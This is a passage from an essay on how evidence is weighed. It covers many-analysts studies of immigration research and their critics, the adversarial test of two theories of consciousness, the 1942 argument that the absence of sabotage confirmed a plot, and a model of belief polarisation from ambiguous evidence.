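It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so they expect supporters of immigration to prefer positive estimates. A reader of the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* objected that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. The researchers' opinions on immigration were almost unrelated to whether they believed the hypothesis beforehand. The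 experiment did not record what each side hoped to find, so the claim of bias needs an auxiliary assumption about it.

The experiment also did not record which analyses the researchers tried and abandoned. They had submitted plans in advance, which should have made it harder to search for an answer they liked, but they could change those plans later. Borjas and Breznau say they cannot tell whether any bias was conscious. They also acknowledge that nine anti-immigration teams are very few, and that some researchers may have hidden unpopular views because the organisers would see their answers.

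### The four teams that dropped out

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced these numbers but concluded that they were a statistical artefact, due mainly to how Borjas and Breznau had classified the teams' disciplines.

The adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others in the same category. A team alone in its category has no comparison, so it has no influence on the estimated effect of politics. This happened to four teams, which submitted 80 estimates between them. Their results went against the ideology hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

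They also found that the effect disappeared when they used the 2022 paper's methods for calculating the estimates and weighting the teams. They ran 84 versions of the analysis, and politics had no statistically significant effect in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it.

Their other objection is that the effect hardly shows before adjusting for discipline, when the gap is only 0.033. For discipline to hide a real effect of politics, something like this would have to be true: the fields with more supporters of immigration also favour methods that give more negative estimates. That could be so, but according to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl complain that the original paper does not explain why it should be.

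If errors follow the normal curve, the gap adjusted for discipline favours a true gap of 0.085 over no gap by a likelihood ratio of about 43 to 1. If the raw gap is about as uncertain as the adjusted one, it favours no gap over a gap of 0.085 by slightly more than 2 to 1. The results from the same 71 teams are therefore fairly strong evidence for bias if one adjusts for discipline, and weak evidence against a bias of that size if one does not.

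In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism. They say it contains no new evidence that would require a correction and that the charge of a "coding error" is "simply false". Their objection to the word "error" is reasonable, because they chose their categories deliberately and had a reason for the choice. They had also described the categories openly in the supplement to their paper, including separate ones for several mixtures of disciplines in three-person teams.

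But a defensible choice can still give a fragile result, and the critics seem to have the stronger argument. The supplement reports a check with 28 categories, one for every combination of disciplines, but these average fewer than three teams each, so the check probably leaves even more teams without a comparison. A second check, which uses only the lead researcher's discipline, is more relevant, and Borjas and Breznau report that it gave similar results. Even so, a conclusion about researchers in general needs new data if it changes when four of the 71 teams are put back in.

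The critics' non-significant result does not show that politics made no difference, because with nine anti-immigration teams a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

### Who draws up the list

Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 versions are an example of multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every combination of choices they consider reasonable and report all the results. They often plot the results in order of size, in what is called a specification curve. Five yes-or-no choices give 32 analyses, and ten give 1,024. The method prevents an author from showing only the most convenient result and lets readers see which choices change the answer.

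Borjas and Breznau had also run many versions of the analysis, 883 in all, and found a statistically significant effect in 88 per cent of them, using a looser threshold than usual. Their critics found such an effect in 3 of their 84 versions, or under 4 per cent. Both pairs analysed the same experiment, and each considered its own list of versions reasonable.

The percentages differ so much because each side chose which versions of the analysis to include. Most of Borjas and Breznau's versions adjusted for discipline, while their critics deliberately avoided the choices they had criticised. The versions are also not independent tests, since they all reuse the same 71 teams. If 800 versions share a faulty assumption, they will agree with each other and may all be wrong. Identifying the choices that separate the two sets of versions is therefore more useful than counting the results in each,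 and the main difference here is how they handle discipline.

Both sides of the wider argument have also questioned their opponents' motives. In a later version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) note that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggests to them that the critics may be biased. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that Borjas's mistakes always make immigration look worse, and treats the new criticism as having refuted the paper's result.

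Ten failures in a row are unlikely to be chance. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* found that 72 per cent of statistically significant estimates in 110 articles from leading journals stayed significant and in the same direction when reanalysed. If each study had a 28 per cent chance of failing, ten in a row would fail about three times in a million. But a long run of failures does not show that the checks were unfair, because people who check other people's work usually choose studies they already doubt. In any case, neither man's record nor the critics' can settle whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

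Other readers took the original finding as support for what they already recommended. A writer for Heterodox Academy, which promotes a wider range of opinion in universities, called it substantial evidence for bringing together researchers who disagree. The experiment is now weak evidence for that advice, though the advice may still be good.

A better test would assign opinions to researchers at random, which nobody can do with people. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports an attempt with programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The experimenters varied the model and the framing of its instructions, and runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about a hypothesis. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the persona given to a program shifted the results even among analyses that passed a check for sound method. These results make Borjas and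 Breznau's mechanism more plausible by showing that a point of view can influence an analysis without making it obviously bad, though they do not show that the human teams behaved this way.

### How common the spread is

Immigration and welfare might be an unusually bad case, since the claim is vague and the data are poorly suited to testing it. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and co-authors, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a much more specific question. In it, 146 teams estimated how much DACA, an American programme for people brought to the country illegally as children, had changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team answered three times, with less freedom each time.

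In the first round, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points, but the highest estimate was an increase of 66 points. One team used data on 681 people and another used more than 29 million records. In the second round, the organisers specified which groups to compare, and this range unexpectedly grew to 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. In the third round, the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the range fell to 2.4 points.

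Data cleaning includes deciding whom to exclude and how to treat missing answers. Researchers rarely discuss it at length, but it seems to have mattered as much as the choices they do discuss. The overall spread of estimates fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, because a few extreme estimates remained. Huntington-Klein and Portner found no effect of the researchers' background or experience.

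The organisers' instructions brought the teams' estimates closer together but also shifted them. The median rose from about 3 points in the first round to 5 in the third, and nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth.

Neither of these experiments can show how often ordinary published research has the same problem, because the organisers chose the questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and co-authors, 2026) instead examined a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses in all.

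Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses found an effect close in size to the original, but 74 per cent supported the original conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Clear contradictions were much rarer than in the immigration experiment. The comparison is imperfect, because each published study had already reported an effect, and Aczel and colleagues had excluded studies whose results they could not reproduce. The reanalysts could also read the original paper, which may have influenced their choices.

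The disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74 per cent chance of supporting the original conclusion, all five would have supported it in about 22 per cent of studies, but they did so in 34 per cent. All five reanalyses supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments, but in fewer than a third of the observational studies. This makes sense, because random assignment leaves fewer differences between groups to adjust for afterwards.

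Reanalysts who rated their own expertise higher did not agree with each other more. Aczel and colleagues also doubt that publishing a plan in advance would reduce the spread much. A published plan stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like best, but two researchers can follow different sensible plans and still get different answers.

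## Two theories of consciousness and a test agreed in advance

Rival researchers can also write one plan together. Popper wanted the people running a test to agree beforehand which results would count as a refutation, but in most of the disputes described so far nobody had done so. Supporters of two theories of consciousness made such an agreement before an experiment whose results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. At least one agreed prediction from each theory failed, but both sides kept their theories.

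### The workspace and the integrated network

Some brain activity comes with experience, such as pain or the sight of a rainbow, and some does not. Global neuronal workspace theory, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, explains the difference by how widely information spreads. Specialised parts of the brain do much of their work without people noticing. The theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it for many of these parts to use at once. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition, and it depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

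In his integrated information theory (IIT), the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi starts from experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have it. He concludes that its parts must influence one another so thoroughly that the whole cannot be described as a collection of separate parts. A quantity called phi measures this, and according to the theory, a system with more phi is more conscious, whether or not it is a brain. Tononi and his colleagues think that phi is probably highest towards the back of the brain, and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness. Critics point out that nobody can currently calculate phi for anything as complex as a human brain.

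Both theories already had plenty of favourable evidence. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of four leading theories of consciousness. Only 15 per cent challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one. Researchers had designed about 35 per cent to test a theory's predictions, and had connected the findings of most others to a theory afterwards. Yaron and her colleagues could also predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support.

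This need not mean that anyone was biased. Someone who thinks consciousness is a broadcast may choose tasks in which people report what they see, while someone who doubts this may avoid them. But if a method tends to produce support for a theory whether or not the theory is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result is only weak evidence for the theory.

### What the rivals agreed

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of opposed views design a study together. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five of these collaborations on theories of consciousness, starting with the Cogitate Consortium. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, three of the survey's four authors, led it. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT.

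All four co-authored *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The two sides and the neutral researchers had agreed on the experiment, each theory's predictions, and how they would interpret the possible results. They also preregistered the study, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before running the final tests. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

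*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants had to spot two particular targets, such as one face and one object. While they looked for a face and an object, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from having to act on it.

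The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways because each has different weaknesses. They scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs but is slow. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. After discarding unusable recordings, the teams used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest. The final tests drew on at most 170 people.

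### Which predictions failed

| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information? | Prefrontal activity should reveal what kind of thing a picture shows and which way it faces. *Kind: yes. Direction: no, apart from a faint trace in MEG.* | The back of the brain should reveal the most, and adding prefrontal activity should not help. *Passed, but its supporters had not treated this as a critical test.* |
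| When is it active? | The prefrontal cortex should ignite when a picture appears and again when it disappears. *Failed: no second burst.* | The back of the brain should stay active for as long as the picture is visible. *Passed, though information about direction faded.* |
| Which areas work together? | The prefrontal cortex should briefly synchronise with areas that respond to faces or objects. *Failed on the registered measure, passed on one added later.* | Areas at the back should stay synchronised throughout. *Failed on both measures.* |

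To find out where the information was, the researchers trained computer programs to guess from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using electrodes at the back of the brain, the programs distinguished faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time. Using prefrontal electrodes, they managed about 70 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, but could not tell which way a face was turned. The electrode data favoured, by between 5 and 9 to 1, the hypothesis that the prefrontal region held no information about direction.

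The missing second burst was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in this analysis showed the predicted pattern, although 123 responded when a picture appeared. The same analysis found a double burst at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect one. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes, under 4 per cent, stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. IIT still passed, because the agreed rule required only that sustained activity and information be present for at least one feature of the pictures.

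Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of sustained synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, but the evidence that synchrony was absent is rather weak. On the registered measure, the electrode data favoured "no synchrony" by between 1.15 to 1 and 4.9 to 1. The patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG covered more of the brain and favoured "no synchrony" by more than 3 to 1.

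The researchers then tried a second measure of connection, partly because the registered one had found so little. The second measure showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects, at the time the workspace theory predicted. The researchers reported this change of plan, but success on a measure chosen after the first one failed is weaker evidence than success on the first would have been.

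### Who took the blame

As with Mercury's orbit, the failed predictions came from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions. Predicting a second burst requires assuming that the workspace theory is true, that broadcasts go through the prefrontal cortex, that participants noticed the picture disappear, and that the electrodes could detect the burst. Since the prediction failed, at least one of these assumptions is false.

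Dehaene blames the third assumption. In the supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, he suggests that participants became aware of each picture and then thought about something else before it disappeared. They may never have been aware of which way it faced, since this did not matter to the task. He also thinks large electrodes are poorly suited to recording from the prefrontal cortex, because neurons with different roles are mixed together there and each electrode combines signals from tens of thousands of them.

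This explanation is plausible, since few people would pay constant attention to hundreds of letters and shapes. A surprise memory test that the consortium had given to other participants indicated that people do see the pictures, but it did not show how long they stay conscious of each one. Still, Dehaene had agreed to an experiment that assumed participants were conscious of each picture for as long as it was visible, and he questioned that assumption when explaining a result he had not predicted.

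It matters how confident he was beforehand that participants would notice the disappearance. Suppose that if the workspace theory is true and participants notice, the chance of finding no second burst is 10 per cent, and that if either condition fails, the chance is 90 per cent. For someone who was 90 per cent sure that participants would notice, the missing burst counts against the theory by 5 to 1. For someone who was only 50 per cent sure, it counts by 1.8 to 1. The missing burst is also a reason to suspect that participants did not notice, but the calculation already includes this, so lowering the initial confidence afterwards and recalculating would count the same evidence twice. The rivals registered their predictions but not their confidence in the assumptions behind them. If they had registered both, readers could now work out how strongly the failed prediction should count against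 the theory.

Dehaene's explanation was not ad hoc, because he proposed ways to test it. Researchers could make an object's disappearance more interesting by having it slide behind a screen, and they could ask participants how long they kept each image in mind. If participants plainly noticed the disappearance and the prefrontal cortex still did not respond, Dehaene could no longer explain the missing response this way.

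He also had a good objection to IIT's success. Neurons in visual areas respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would have expected some activity there for as long as a picture was visible, and the prediction was not risky in Popper's sense. The workspace theory allows the same activity but treats it as unconscious, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is close to 1. And if participants stopped being conscious of the pictures early, as Dehaene suggests, activity at the back of the brain outlasted the experience it was supposed to explain.

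Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony, and they too blamed auxiliary assumptions. They pointed to the 12 electrodes, which is fair. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. It had, because too few electrodes met the rule, but it got similar results when it used only those that were active during the task. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The consortium did find some there, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a direct response to the picture's appearance. According to the theory, it should have lasted as long as the experience.

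So both sides blamed only the auxiliary assumptions, and neither gave up any of its core theory. Ferrante and colleagues had expected this. They wrote that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they had tested claims about where in the brain it operates, which supporters could change while keeping the core. They followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successes, and they declined to name a winner. One of them, Rony Hirschhorn, told Middlebrooks (2025), host of the podcast Brain Inspired, that "both theories have some homework to do".

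### The next test

By Lakatos's standard, the two sides should now predict something new. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a second collaboration between supporters of the same theories, this time with macaques and mice. Koch and Tononi are again among the authors, as is Lionel Naccache, who supports the workspace theory. The researchers will record from individual neurons, which addresses Dehaene's complaint about large electrodes. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and light in mice, and they intend to keep collecting data until the evidence is at least 10 to 1.

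Disrupting brain activity is a better test than observing it, because the theories disagree about what the disruption should do. The workspace theory predicts that disrupting the prefrontal cortex will change what researchers can learn about a picture or sound from activity in the parietal cortex, further back. IIT predicts that the information will survive there or in the sensory areas. But the pass marks allow both theories to pass on the same result. Suppose researchers silence a mouse's prefrontal cortex, and a program's accuracy at identifying the picture or sound from brain activity falls from 90 to 70 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The workspace theory passes because accuracy fell, and IIT passes because it is still above chance.

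The workspace theory's predictions about timing have also changed. For the human experiment, its supporters had registered a prediction of a second burst, with the information held silently between the two bursts. Gibbons and colleagues now describe the second burst as "not a direct prediction" of the theory, because it should occur only if the subject is aware that the stimulus has ended. They also now expect the workspace to keep the information active for as long as the subject is conscious of it. Yet the theory would pass the timing test with only a response at the start, in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and electrodes had already shown the prefrontal part of this response in humans. The theory has become less risky on this point, although the experiments that interfere with the brain make it riskier on another.

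The new plan again assumes that the subjects consciously perceive what the researchers show or play to them, because the stimuli are strong and nothing competes with them. If a prediction fails, a supporter of either theory could question this assumption again, and the dispute will be harder to settle because mice can't report what they noticed.

Supporters of the workspace theory have also reinterpreted the human results. They argue in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that the experiment confirmed ignition in the predicted period. They give that period as 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, but the registered period was 300 to 500. They add that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test their most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That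 is true, but everyone knew it when they agreed to the design. The consortium had chosen clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failure on a weak signal. According to Dehaene, its second experiment will compare conscious with unconscious processing.

### What the agreement settled

The rivals' agreement made it hard to deny that some predictions had failed. Dehaene accepts that the missing second burst is a challenge, and Tononi's side accepts that it did not find the synchrony it expected. Only 15 per cent of earlier experiments challenged any theory, so one that challenged two is a real improvement. Readers of the later papers can also check them against the agreement to see where a prediction has changed.

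It did much less to help people choose between the theories. The agreed predictions mostly concerned different parts of the brain, so both theories could pass, or both could fail, in the same experiment. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that a test can decide between theories only where they make opposed predictions, and that a failed prediction counts against every theory that shares it. For example, the prefrontal cortex also supplies the content of experience in some other theories, so they too must explain why it held so little information about direction.

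The two sides had marked some predictions as more important than others, but they had also not agreed on a rule for combining results, such as a clear failure in one recording method and an uncertain result in another. Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative way of doing this. Without one, readers will weigh the same results differently, much as the 71 teams drew different conclusions from similar numbers. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, examined some of the field's most widely debated evidence and concluded that researchers have struggled to use it to advance the disputes between theories.

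### The charge of pseudoscience

Some critics thought the experiment had left out the part of IIT that mattered. The consortium had presented early results in New York in 2023, and news reports portrayed IIT as the winner. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that journalists called the theory "leading" or "well-established" when dozens of others exist. Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a public protest.

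More than 100 academics signed the resulting letter, which appeared online that September and called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the theory implies that unlikely things, perhaps even plants, are conscious. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they wrote that the label should apply until researchers could test the theory as a whole, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share.

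The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues), a reply by the theory's supporters, answered that the theory accounts for experience in objective, testable terms and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. The reply also said that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which holds that consciousness is a kind of computation. The New York Times (2025) quotes the supporters' remark that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". A third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025), assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive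 lessons from the dispute.

Talk of a crisis is a weak reply, because it suggests why people might attack the theory but doesn't address whether they are right. But the critics' standard is too strict, since physicists need auxiliary assumptions too. The experiment did not test the core of the workspace theory either.

The critics' better argument is that IIT's core is only loosely connected to its predictions. An astronomer can calculate Mercury's orbit from Newton's law and the known planets, but Tononi and his colleagues cannot calculate phi for a brain. They based their claim about the back of the brain on a conjecture that its dense, grid-like connections ought to produce a lot of integrated information. If the back of the brain turned out not to matter, they could give up that conjecture and keep the theory. For the same reason, evidence that it does matter gives little support to the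 claim that consciousness is integrated information. It is also hard to think of any observation that would show a plant is not slightly conscious.

By Popper's definition, the core of IIT does not yet seem falsifiable by itself, but the claims its supporters have added about the human brain are. "Pseudoscience" still seems the wrong word for IIT, because Popper used the charge mainly against people who could explain any result and never said what would count against them. Tononi and his colleagues said what result would count against them, let other people look for it, and reported in print that their prediction had not succeeded.

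## The missing sabotage of 1942 and the arithmetic of unclear evidence

In February 1942, General John DeWitt commanded the American army on the West Coast and suspected people of Japanese descent of planning sabotage. When none occurred, he told the War Department that this was a sign it would. Unlike Tononi and his colleagues, he treated the absence of what he expected as support for his view. The government then forced more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes. In California, about two-thirds of the Japanese population were American citizens by birth.

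### An ominous silence

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 and then won a series of victories in Asia and the Pacific. Many Americans feared a "fifth column", a hidden group of residents who would help the enemy. On 14 February, DeWitt asked for the power to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the coast. *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), a federal commission's report on the removal, quotes his claim that the lack of sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order authorizing the removal on 19 February 1942.

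Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, argued similarly before a congressional committee on 21 February. He called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, 1942). He thought the enemy had timed its sabotage for a later date. The chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before an attack, and Warren agreed. He said minor incidents would have made the authorities too alert for anything larger to succeed.

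The newspapers carried the same idea. Walter Lippmann, who had warned twenty years earlier that people mistake their simplified pictures of the world for the world itself, wrote a column about the danger of sabotage. Another columnist, Westbrook Pegler, summarised Lippmann as saying that the enemy was holding back a well-organised blow until it could do the most damage.

People who had investigated the danger were much calmer. Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who gathered information for Roosevelt, reported a month before Pearl Harbor that most local Japanese were loyal or, at worst, hoped to be left alone, though he expected some sabotage, mainly by agents sent from Japan. K. D. Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had helped break up a Japanese spy ring, estimated in January 1942 that about 3,500 people nationwide might act as spies or saboteurs, and that they could be identified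 individually. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, wrote that the demand for mass removal came from public and political pressure rather than facts. DeWitt seems not to have consulted any of them.

Munson also had an answer to Warren. If saboteurs were waiting for an attack, they should have struck when Japan attacked Hawaii. Many people of Japanese descent lived there, and none of these residents had helped with sabotage. Munson called an attack "the proof of the pudding". But Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, had told reporters in December that a fifth column had been very effective in Hawaii. The commission found no basis for this claim, and the government did not promptly correct it. Warren mentioned Pearl Harbor as if it supported him, and he may have believed it did.

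The commission noted that the government had never claimed to have evidence of sabotage or spying by Japanese Americans on the coast before the order. It called DeWitt's argument about as vicious and unprofessional as military reasoning could be. The viciousness lay mostly in his premise that "the Japanese race is an enemy race" regardless of its members' citizenship. His inference from the lack of sabotage contains a separate mistake that someone without his prejudices could also make.

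### The average of the possible answers

Let H be the hypothesis that there was a plot, and E an event that might or might not happen. Probability theory requires that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it. Some writers call this conservation of expected evidence. Like Bayes' rule, it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it means that the possible outcomes cannot all make someone more confident. If sabotage would have raised DeWitt's suspicion, its absence had to lower it, because the prior is an average of the two posteriors and cannot be smaller than both.

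Suppose he first gave a plot a probability of 0.20. The chance of seeing no sabotage by mid-February was 0.5 if there was a plot and 0.99 if there was none.

| By mid-February | Plot | No plot | Total | Probability of a plot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 | 0.892 | 0.100/0.892 = 0.11 |
| Sabotage | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 0.108 | 0.100/0.108 = 0.93 |

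Sabotage would have raised his suspicion from 0.20 to 0.93, and its absence should have lowered it to 0.11. The rise is much larger than the fall because sabotage was unlikely. Weighted by the chances of sabotage (0.108) and no sabotage (0.892), the two posteriors average exactly 0.20 before rounding.

These figures are invented, and a more suspicious man would have started with a higher probability. If DeWitt had been 99 per cent sure of a plot, he should still have been about 98 per cent sure after the quiet weeks. He could reasonably have said that he was almost as worried as before, but under probability theory the quiet could have confirmed his fears only if sabotage would have reduced them.

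### A plot that waits

Warren's version deserves more consideration because he explained why saboteurs might wait. The figure of 0.5 can already allow for this. Suppose half of the original 0.20 belongs to an impatient plot, which had a 99 per cent chance of striking by February, and half to a patient one, which had a 99 per cent chance of waiting. The quiet weeks almost eliminate the impatient plot and raise the probability of the patient one from 0.10 to 0.11. Warren could correctly have said that any plot was now almost certainly a patient one. But a plot of any kind had also become less likely, because the probability of the impatient plot fell by far more than that of the patient one rose.

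If he was sure that any plotters would wait, the lack of sabotage was about equally probable with or without a plot. The likelihood ratio was then about 1, so the lack of sabotage was almost no evidence for or against a plot.

The absence of sabotage is evidence of a plot only if sabotage is less likely with a plot than without one. This is possible. Munson expected an occasional act by a lone fanatic, and the organisers of a serious plot might have kept such people under control. Suppose the chance of sabotage was 10 per cent without a plot and 1 per cent with one. The quiet weeks would then raise the probability of a plot from 0.20 to just under 0.22. But an act of sabotage would have lowered it to about 0.02, so anyone who relies on this argument must accept that sabotage would have been strong evidence against a plot.

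Warren came close to accepting this when he said that minor sabotage would have put the authorities on guard. But that is a reason to think a plot would fail, not that there was no plot. DeWitt's headquarters did not find signs of sabotage reassuring. Hoover mocked the army for panicking about damaged power lines at a dam, where cattle had been scratching their backs on the wires.

None of this means that missing evidence always counts for much. If a hypothesis would produce a visible sign with probability s when it is true and f when it is false, the absence of the sign multiplies the odds by:

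(1 − s) / (1 − f)

When f is 0.01, an s of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.96, which barely changes the odds, while an s of 0.95 gives a ratio of 0.05. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is nearly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second. In Wykstra's example, a needle looks the same with or without bacteria, so s and f are equal.

Warren used a second missing sign, for which the ratio was probably close to 1. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversion. All of them said no, which he found almost unbelievable. Yet he had just told the committee that local officers were under instructions to leave such matters to the FBI. Ringle had a network of informants among American-born Japanese and shared it with the FBI. Loyal people with something to report had good reason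 to go to federal agents, so the sheriffs would have heard little even from them.

Even an 11 per cent chance of a plot might have justified guards on bridges and aircraft factories, because sabotage could have been disastrous. DeWitt also had a personal reason for caution. The army had just removed General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, and DeWitt said he was "not going to be a second General Short". But the case for precautions rests on the harm of being wrong, and it does not make the absence of sabotage evidence of a plot. It also has to allow for the harm the precautions could do. Ringle warned that discrimination was the thing most likely to provoke sabotage, and a British intelligence officer pointed out that Japan had probably employed more white agents than Japanese ones.

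### Cattle, brush fires and coyotes

The reports of damaged power lines and of "arrows of fire" near Seattle, where a farmer was burning brush, were ambiguous. The army and navy even reported each other's radio broadcasts as Japanese. People who already expected sabotage took such reports as signs of it.

Reading a report in light of what one already believes is not a mistake in itself. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley, California, who says that a coyote walked past her house. Someone who knows that coyotes live in the nearby hills will believe her, but if she says it was a polar bear, he will assume that she is wrong. He is right to treat the two reports differently, even though they come from the same witness.

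The mistake, as Lord and colleagues said of the students in their study, is to count the belief twice. Suppose a woman saw a grey shape at dusk, and a man sensibly guesses that it was a coyote because coyotes are common in the area. If he later remembers the shape as one more coyote, he will treat his guess as further proof that coyotes are common.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this mistake. The world is in one of two states, A or B, and a person receives a long series of items of evidence. Each clear item points to the true state with a probability p, which is greater than one half. The other items are unclear and turn up equally often in both states, so they carry no information about which state is true. Someone who remembered every item exactly as it came would ignore the unclear ones and eventually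 learn the truth.

The people in the model have a more limited memory. They read each unclear item as a sign of whichever state they currently think more likely, and they remember only that reading. Later they cannot tell the unclear item from a clear one, and they update their beliefs as if it had been clear.

### Twenty items and two certainties

Suppose Ann gives explanation A a probability of 60 per cent and Ben gives it 40. Twelve unclear items of evidence arrive, followed by four clear ones for A and four for B. Each clear item doubles the odds of the explanation it supports, which is the correct weight if clear items point to the right explanation two times in three.

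If Ann and Ben set the unclear items aside, the clear ones cancel out and neither of them moves. Ann ends at 60:40 for A, and Ben at 60:40 for B. If they read the unclear items by their beliefs, Ann counts all twelve for A. Her odds of 1.5 to 1 double twelve times:

1.5 × 2¹² = 6,144

She now thinks A is 6,144 times as likely as B. Ben counts the same twelve items for B and reaches the same odds in favour of B. The clear items come too late to change either mind, and they cancel out as before. Both have gone from a slight leaning to near certainty, although the evidence as a whole favoured neither side.

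The order of the items also matters, which it never does under Bayes' rule. The last row of the table uses the same twenty items but puts the four clear items for B first and the four for A last.

| How they treat the items | Ann ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Set the unclear ones aside | 1.5 to 1 for A | 1.5 to 1 for B |
| Read them by belief, unclear items first | 6,144 to 1 for A | 6,144 to 1 for B |
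| Read them by belief, clear items for B first | 2,731 to 1 for B | 6,144 to 1 for B |

In the last row, the early items lead Ann to favour B, so she reads every unclear item as B too. She and Ben now agree, with no more basis than when they disagreed. An early false report, such as Knox's about Hawaii, could have the same effect if people heard it before much else.

More evidence does not necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose that A is true but Ben believes B. He stores every unclear item as evidence for B, along with the third of the clear items that happen to point the wrong way. If more than a quarter of all the items are unclear, these together make up more than half of what he stores. His memory then tends to support B more strongly the longer he looks. In general, a false belief can sustain itself in this way if the share of unclear items is greater than:

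(p − ½) / p

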